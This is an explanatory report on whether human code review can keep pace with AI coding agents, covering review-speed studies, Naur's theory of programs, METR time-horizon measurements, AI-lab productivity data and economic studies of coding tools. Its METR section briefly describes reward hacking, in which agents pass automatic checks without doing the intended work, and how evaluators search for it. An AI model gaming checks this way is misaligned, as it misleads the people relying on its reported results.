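# Can AI write software faster than people can review and understand it?

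## How code is reviewed and how much a person can read

In code review, someone other than the author of a change to a program reads the change and approves it. The practice took formal shape in the 1970s and is now normal in companies and in open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and improve. For most of its history, it depended on code being slow to write and quick to read, which let experienced engineers keep up with whatever their junior colleagues produced, as Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review*.

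AI has upset that balance. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task and then reads, writes, runs and corrects code by itself. It can write a thousand lines faster than a person can read a page, and people read about as fast as they always have. Whether review can keep up, and what might replace the parts that can't, depends on what reviewers do and how much of it they can do.

### The path of a change

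Suppose an online shop charges for delivery on orders that should ship free. A programmer finds the code that calculates the delivery price, edits a few lines, and opens a pull request, which submits the change for approval before it joins the main code. The pull request shows the old and new lines together (a "diff"), with a short description of what changed and why. A set of small programs, called a test suite, automatically runs the software and checks that it gives the expected results. A colleague reads the diff and either asks for corrections or approves it. Someone then merges the change into the main code, and it reaches customers in the next release. If it causes problems there, engineers can take it out again, which is called reverting it.

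*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) described code review at Google, using the logs of about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016. Developers first checked their own diff and the output of automatic analysers, then sent the diff to a reviewer, who commented on particular lines. A failed automatic check blocked the change unless the developer explicitly overrode it. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections.

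How much AI changes this process depends on the tool. Autocomplete barely changes it, because the programmer still accepts or rejects each suggestion of a few words or lines while typing. A person has therefore at least glanced at every line before review.

With an interactive agent, such as Claude Code in the terminal, the programmer describes the delivery fault in a sentence or two. The agent searches the files, edits them, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. Monperrus (2026) calls this cycle the agentic loop in *The End of Code Review*. The programmer can interrupt and redirect the agent, and can choose whether to read the result before putting their name to it.

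An autonomous agent can pick up a fault report, write and test the fix, and open the pull request without anyone watching. The reviewer may then be "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", as a developer quoted by Osmani put it. A human author could have explained the change, but the reasoning an agent usually does tends to be lost once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to work out the purpose from the code.

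Reviewers may also no longer be able to tell from code how much effort its author made, or whether the author understands it and takes ownership of it. That is the premise of *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 more. Among the few hundred who compared the present with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. One interviewee used to be less strict with colleagues who reliably wrote working code, and now checks every pull request as closely as an intern's.

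### What review is for

Michael Fagan formalised code review at IBM in 1976 as a way to find faults. In his "inspections", the author and reviewers prepared separately, met in person to go through the code, and followed up on the corrections afterwards. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book from the toolmaker SmartBear, gives the amount of code under inspection as up to 250 lines. Inspections found faults, but they were slow and hard to schedule, and most organisations gradually moved to the lighter, tool-based review recorded in Google's logs.

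Finding faults is still the most common reason people give for reviewing code. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), and 44% ranked it first. They also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small slips of logic. The largest group, 29%, proposed improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts, and the second largest came from people trying to understand the change. Mäntylä and Lassenius similarly report in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* that 75% of the defects found in 32 industrial and student reviews did not affect the software's visible behavior, but fixing them made the code easier to understand and modify.

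Review is still useful against faults. One comment that stops a payment system from failing is worth many comments about names, and a count of comments leaves out the faults that authors fix because they know a colleague will look. The Microsoft evidence may explain why reviewers miss deep faults. Respondents rated finding faults as the review goal that requires the most understanding of the change, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Reviewers who know a file well, mostly because they have worked on it, give deeper comments and catch subtler problems.

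An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, and that catching bugs was welcome but secondary. To that end, Google requires each change to be approved by an owner of the code it touches and by someone who vouches that it follows the company's conventions, which keeps a design consistent when thousands of people edit it. Review also spreads knowledge. Google's engineers had seen noticeably more files than they had edited, because they had reviewed the rest.

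Responsibility is another reason for code review. Managers at Microsoft wanted to be sure that nobody could slip in a change secretly. Opponents in the current argument over AI more or less agree that responsibility matters. Osmani, who wants people to keep control of the important changes, notes that you cannot page a model at 3am. Monperrus, who wants to end mandatory human review, would still keep human approval for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable.

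### How fast people read code

The best-known guideline in code review is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. It comes from a study that SmartBear, which sells review software, ran with a team at Cisco and finished in May 2006. According to SmartBear's own summary in CM Crossroads, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months, covering every change to a teleconferencing product. They found far fewer defects per thousand lines in changes longer than 200 lines, so SmartBear called 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advised reading no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It said that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

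The study is large and covers real work, but it has a lot of weaknesses. Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* identifies many of them from the full write-up. The developers used SmartBear's own product, and the company later used the study in its marketing. The defect records were unreliable, so the analysts took a random sample of 300 of the 2,500 reviews and counted defects from the discussions. They found none in 61% of the sample. A "defect" was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, which includes matters of taste. There was no control group, and different reviewers spent very different amounts of time on the same code.

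The measure is also unreliable. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so "defects per thousand lines" is only the number found divided by the number of lines reviewed. SmartBear also reported that reviewers found around 15 defects an hour, largely regardless of the size of the change. If that is right, the measured density must fall as people review faster. At 300 lines an hour, 15 defects an hour is 50 per thousand lines; at 900 lines an hour, it is about 17. The curve slopes down smoothly, so it gives no particular reason to set a cutoff at 200 or 400.

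Older data at least partly fit this reading. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects results from earlier code inspections, including Russell's from 1991 and Basili and Perricone's, which it dates to 1993. The last column below is speed multiplied by detection rate.

| Study | Lines read per hour | Share of lines in which inspectors found errors | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
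| Russell | 150 | 3.7% | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 1.5% | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 0.8% | 6.0 |
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 0.6% | 1.2 |

At five times the speed, Russell's inspectors found 78% fewer errors per line but nearly the same number per hour. Basili and Perricone's figures are messier, and their slowest readers found the fewest errors per hour. So "200 to 400 lines" is a sensible habit, but the evidence for it is weak. There is better evidence that hurried readers miss a larger share of the errors, since several studies using different methods found this.

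No single review speed is correct. The spreadsheet paper derives 100 to 200 lines an hour from the custom of inspecting a module of 200 to 400 lines within two hours. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) measured about 630 lines an hour, but that figure includes blank lines and comments, and checklists directed the inspectors to particular parts of the code. The size of a change probably matters independently of review speed. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports evidence that larger and more complex changes make reviewers perform worse, and that people with more working memory are better at finding defects whose causes are spread across a program.

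Judging by these numbers, some current illustrations seem to overstate how fast people can review code. The consultancy Thoughtworks contrasts an agent that writes 500 lines in five seconds with an engineer who needs thirty minutes to review them thoroughly. That engineer is reading 1,000 lines an hour, a speed at which SmartBear assumed reviewers weren't actually looking at the code.

Review capacity also depends on how many hours developers spend reviewing. In Google's logs from 2016, developers reviewed for an average of 3.2 hours a week. Monperrus cites the same Google study as showing 10 to 15% of working hours, but 3.2 hours is 8% of a 40-hour week. In the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues, the median respondent reported 6 to 10 hours a week. The survey and Google figures aren't directly comparable, because one comes from memory and the other from tool logs, at different companies.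 Few developers seem keen to review more. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) recalls earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review.

### Naur's argument: a program is a theory

Even if a reviewer reads and approves every line, the team may not understand its software. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are by-products.

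Naur called this knowledge a theory, borrowing the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond anything in the documents. The programmer can say which part of the world each part of the code corresponds to, explain why the code is the way it is, and see where a requested feature belongs by recognizing how it resembles what the program already does.

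Naur's main case is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and group B had to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer. B was capable and motivated, and had the full program text, extensive design notes and advice from group A. But in several major cases B proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation. A's members spotted the problem instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing design. Later, other programmers took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made that structure useless.

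Bad additions of this kind can still work, which makes them hard to catch in review. Naur observed that a programmer can usually make a given modification in many ways that all produce correct behavior, but only some of them fit the program's theory. A test suite won't reveal which ones fit, and a reviewer who lacks the theory won't see it either. Approving a change only requires finding no reason to reject it, whereas understanding it, in Naur's sense, means being able to defend it and build the next change on it. A team can therefore approve every change for a year and understand the program less at the end than at the start, a loss that some authors now call cognitive debt.

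Naur wrote that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and gives useful results, and that nobody can revive it from documentation alone. That claim looks too strong. His evidence is two cases, from his own experience or that of people he knew, and he conceded that an attempted revival might yield a theory, though a costly and somewhat different one. People still disagree about how much of the theory can be written down. Osmani thinks missing intent is largely a tooling problem, and proposes that the agent record what it was trying to do and what it ruled out, and attach that to the pull request. Naur would have answered that group B had all that and more. Such a record surely helps a reviewer judge one change, but Naur's argument gives less hope that many of them together would let someone understand the whole program.

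### When output triples

Suppose ten engineers each review code for 5 hours a week at 300 lines an hour. Together they can read 10 × 5 × 300 = 15,000 lines a week, which is enough to cover the 12,000 they write. Then they adopt coding agents, and their output triples to 36,000 lines a week. An increase of that size is plausible. Houck reports that over a year at Meta, the lines in each change rose 106% and the changes per developer rose 51%, which together mean about three times as much code per developer.

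If the team carries on submitting everything, one of these has to happen, or some mixture:

- Each engineer reviews for 12 hours a week instead of 5.
- Each engineer reads at 720 lines an hour instead of 300.
- The team merges 21,000 lines a week, or 58% of its output, unread.
- The queue grows by 21,000 lines a week.

Letting the review queue grow is the least sustainable option. After ten weeks, 210,000 lines are waiting, which would take 14 weeks to read, and the code they were meant to fit has since changed. Twelve hours of review a week is possible, but it takes up 30% of a 40-hour week and requires eight to twelve sessions of the length SmartBear recommends.

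Skimming all of the code at 720 lines an hour may be no more responsible than leaving 58% of it unread. If reviewers catch a roughly constant number of faults per hour, as Russell's did, then fifty hours of skimming everything will find about as many faults as fifty hours of carefully reading a random 42%. Careful reading finds more when reviewers choose that 42% well instead of at random.

Some lines take longer to review than others, which the calculation doesn't account for. Agents write a lot of repetitive code that a person can understand at a glance. But 300 lines an hour may be optimistic when the reviewer must first work out what a change is for.

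Teams have four ways to respond. The first is to submit fewer and smaller changes, and only ones the author has checked. Newman and colleagues asked which practices outside AI review helped most, and 27% of respondents put an expected self-review before submission among their top two, more than chose any other practice. Teams that submit less give up some of the extra output.

Unless someone decides otherwise, reviewers end up reading faster. In the same survey, 42% of respondents felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted authoring, while 13% felt it less often. 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often.

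Many reviewers already read selectively, with 57% of respondents saying they now choose what to focus on within a pull request. Meta has also built a system that selects which changes need a human reader at all.

The last response is to trust another kind of check, such as an AI reviewer, a demanding test suite or a mathematical proof. Monperrus argues that everyone will eventually do this, because people who must review every change will start approving code without properly checking it as the queue grows. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI review had no less trouble keeping up, though overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use it. Monperrus acknowledges that colleagues pass on much of what they know in the informal talk around a review, and he expects organisations to need pair programming and structured mentorship to replace it.

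## How fast AI coding ability is growing

The more often an agent gets its work right, the less of it people have to check. The best-known measure of agents' reliability comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. By May 2026, METR estimated the leading model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

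A model with a longer time horizon doesn't necessarily need less checking. Longer tasks usually produce more code, and the model still fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

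Agents nearly always manage the shortest tasks and often fail at the longest. METR plots success against task length, on a scale where each step multiplies the length by the same factor, and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

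A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely between tasks near the horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails a task will therefore often fail it again.

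Agents sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the work it was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models and keyword searches, and then several people examine the suspicious runs and correct the scores. The roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation take about a day in theory, but checking them and repairing broken tasks and equipment usually extends the evaluation to at least one to two weeks.

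METR's tasks are tidier than most programming jobs because each is self-contained and has a clear definition of success. The people METR times have never seen the code before, so a 2-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that the tasks involve no coordination, rarely limit the agent's resources and rarely punish mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons not to read a model's time horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to it, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that models are improving, since every model faces the same tasks.

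### From four minutes to sixteen hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. METR has since added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
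| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170 for its Time Horizon 1.1 update. The 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth per year), about every 131 days since 2023 (6.9-fold) and about every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold).

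These rates depend on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was faster.

The human times are another source of error, because METR treats them as exact. It leaves out people's failed attempts, and some tasks have only an estimated time. A pseudonymous analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reran the calculation with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's data are therefore more reliable for how fast the horizon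 is growing than for how long it is. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to time stronger programmers on the harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

### What the two horizons mean for checking

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points fix the whole logistic curve. It is easiest to work with in odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure. At 12 hours the odds are 1 to 1, and at 70 minutes they are 4 to 1. So making a task about ten times shorter multiplies the odds by four, which gives:

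odds of success = (12 ÷ task length in hours)^0.6

For an 8-hour task, the odds are (12 ÷ 8)^0.6, or about 1.27 to 1, which is a 56% chance. For a 48-hour task, the odds are about 0.44 to 1, or 30%.

| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance of success | Failures in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 5 |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 20 |
| 4 hours | 66% | 34 |
| 8 hours | 56% | 44 |
| 48 hours | 30% | 70 |

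The figures for very short tasks are the least certain, because the curve has to stretch a long way to reach them.

Opus 4.6 fails at about a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of 70-minute ones. Because no task length separates the work it can do from the work it can't, someone or something has to check nearly all of it. A model with the same 50% horizon as Opus 4.6, 12 hours, but an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have a much steeper curve, failing at only about 1 in 44 four-hour tasks and almost no one-hour tasks. A team could give that model any task under four hours, check very little, and keep the longer jobs for people.

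Splitting a job into smaller pieces doesn't avoid this. Suppose a team divides an 8-hour job into seven pieces of about 70 minutes, each with an 80% chance of success. If the pieces succeed or fail independently, all seven come out right only 21% of the time, which is worse than the 56% for the job done whole. Splitting helps when someone catches each failure before the next piece builds on it. The team would then need about nine attempts on average, provided that a second try has the same chance as the first, which GPT-5's repeated failures make doubtful. (METR also picks tasks that can't easily be divided, so real jobs may behave differently.)

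In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that a chart based on 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance, and that nobody has measured horizons at 95% or 99%. METR agrees that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would spoil the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

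The 80% horizon has risen quickly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the model's 50% horizon is 16 hours, it would succeed at about 94% of one-hour tasks, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6. The 94% figure would be somewhat lower if the 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, which METR's tasks can't rule out.

### Why measurement is getting harder

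Unless a model fails some of METR's tasks, the data give little sign of the task length at which its success rate drops. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so the interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that this wide range makes it hard to tell whether the jump in early 2026 was real or a statistical accident. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks.

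Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take 8 hours or more. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Models are weaker at work that takes judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

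Models still improved on the evaluation-design tasks. A year earlier METR had rated models "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That rating seems slightly at odds with the verdict that no design was useful, though perhaps a design can be competent without being one that METR would use. Someone had to read and judge each design, which is slower than running a test and leaves more room for disagreement. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

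Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to show. This matters for code review because Naur's question of whether a change fits a program's design is hard to train for in this way. METR's newer tasks are meant to measure a similar kind of judgement.

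METR has also tried measuring AI ability in money. Its "expenditure horizon", explained in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is cheaper, and above it the person is. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out, on careful checking, to be random noise. Stronger models have come out since, but the method has no fixed upper limit, because a contestant can always try to make the training faster.

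Timing programmers on individual tasks with and without AI is less informative than it used to be, because many developers now run several agents at once, as METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

### Success rates in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026 estimates how often AI agents completed tasks that the company's researchers delegated to them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

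Success rates varied widely by task, and OpenAI's agents did worse at some demanding kinds of software engineering than at monitoring other software. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch training runs, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories of work, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI also found that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

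The method has weak points. OpenAI's earlier report of the same title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains that an AI agent classified the outcomes and that OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The task lengths are estimates, since nobody timed a person doing the same work. The news site Infobae reports another caveat in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), which is that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to give agents the jobs agents do well, success would rise without any change in the models, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks.

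In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. Nobody can closely follow all of that work, so researchers must rely on the agents' own tests and reports for much of it.

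A separate METR study asked maintainers, the people who decide what an open-source project accepts, to judge AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. They would have rejected about half. If that share held generally, a model that passes the tests on 70% of a benchmark's tasks would produce acceptable changes on only about 35%. A rejected change may need only a small correction, and human contributors often have to revise their work too. But somebody has to read the change to find out what is wrong with it, and the benchmark score doesn't include that time.

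### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that charts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. Using internal data from OpenAI and similar data from Google, he estimated the 80% horizon, the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Other analysts had extended METR's trend to the newest models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and their estimates were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

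Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates concern work inside a company whose researchers know the code. Naam accepts that an expert might be as much as 10 times faster than the people METR timed. A full factor of 10 would shrink the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. The extrapolation is another weakness, attributable more to the analysts who made it than to METR's measurements.

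An AI agent can be useful before it can work alone, since one that needs correcting every half hour can still save a researcher a lot of time. Infobae describes an informal OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model.

The claim about slow growth is harder to answer, but OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough test. For each month, we can draw a logistic curve through the two success rates, placing each at the middle of its band of task lengths, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The March curve has a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The October curve has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

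| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's 131 days, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% result is uncertain because it concerns tasks far shorter than any in the data. Its close match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly coincidence, since his figure includes an allowance for flawed tasks and tools. Still, the result fits his argument and suggests that both sides may be right about different things. Agents are attempting longer work and succeeding at it more often, but they remain unreliable on fairly short work. A team using them gets more useful output but still has to check it.

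### Whether progress is speeding up

AI companies use their models to develop the next ones, which could make models improve faster. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this and published the result on 5 November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR relied largely on this index to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks. It thinks the rate is roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

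METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but is very unsure of that share. It is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company for access.

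The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's own earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. With only public models, one could argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos Preview, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the acceleration is real, concedes this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development).

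METR gives several reasons its figure could be misleading. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make progress since then look faster by comparison. The index also uses only easily verified tasks, so it could overstate how much the models have improved at other work. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight because people made them with little thought and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

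Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress in algorithms, computing power or data over the coming year. METR isn't confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

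## Two economic studies of AI coding tools

A company whose agents write code several times faster won't necessarily deliver software several times faster, because people still have to review the code, fit it into the program, test it and release it. Two groups of economists have measured how much of the gain remains after those steps. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied 720,542 engineers at 655 companies. Both groups found that AI increases the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

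### METR's trial of early 2025

In mid-2025, the most careful evidence available, a randomised trial by METR, suggested that AI made experienced programmers slower. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the trial, which ran from February to June that year. Sixteen developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each about an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but still estimated that it had made them 20% more productive.

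METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. The following February, METR (2026) announced that the data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Others joined but held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Both choices exclude cases where AI probably helps most, so the trial likely understates the benefit.

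METR now thinks that recent models speed developers up, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" on the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. The trial is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of their speed.

### Comparing developers before and after adoption

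If programmers won't give up AI for an experiment, researchers can still study what changed when those programmers adopted it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub records with confidential Microsoft data on who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They identified users of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from traces these agents leave in public projects. They could then compare autocomplete in 2022 with interactive and autonomous agents in 2025.

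The economists used a matched event study, which lines people up by the date of some event, here their first use of an AI tool, and follows what they do before and after it. Programmers might pick up a new tool just as they start a busy spell, when they would have written more code anyway. So the economists matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks, and opened a pull request on the matching date. They took the match's activity from one year earlier because by 2025 many programmers were using AI without leaving any public trace, so an apparent non-user from the same year might well have been a user.

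A commit is a set of related edits that a programmer saves together. Suppose an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 22, a rise of 120%. If the match went from 10 to 11 over the same weeks of the previous year, a rise of 10%, the tool's estimated effect is the difference, 110 percentage points. The main estimates come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the early burst of experimentation is over.

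Several checks support the method. Adopters and their matches followed parallel paths before adoption. The economists also ran the same analysis on people who started paying for GitHub Pro, a subscription with no AI features, and found a burst of activity that soon disappeared. Users of Docker, a tool for packaging software, kept a gain of 23%. Some of that may be a real benefit of Docker, so the economists treat 23% as an upper bound on the error from busy spells, far below the 109% increase in commits from interactive agents. The gain from Claude Code also jumped when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, which is hard to explain by busy spells.

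The main data cover only public projects, though GitHub's internal records suggest that this is less of a problem than it sounds. Demirer and colleagues had identified only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent but could see 73% of what those people did with it.

### How the gain shrinks on the way to a release

The table shows the increase at each stage, from lines of code to releases, which are packaged versions for people to use. The last column is the sum of the first three and represents a developer who uses all the tools.

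| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none | about 30% |

Autonomous agents add nothing to the last row because they can't publish releases themselves. They add more pull requests than commits because they open pull requests without help.

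Agents write wordy code, which probably inflates the number of lines, and perhaps of files, without any extra work getting done. But this doesn't explain why commits rose 180% while releases rose only 30%. The gains from autocomplete shrink in a similar way, even though the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

The percentages average each developer's own gain, so they don't measure growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The least active quarter of developers gained most from interactive agents, with 217% more commits, against 62% for the most active quarter, so the total amount of work on GitHub has risen by much less than 180%.

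The release figures also leave out most adopters. A percentage gain can't be calculated from zero, so the economists excluded everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, leaving only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters. If people who publish releases are busier than average, and busy developers gain less, then part of the drop from the gain in commits to the gain in releases comes from measuring different people. Demirer and colleagues still found the drop when they analyzed developers at different levels of activity separately, so this probably doesn't explain all of it.

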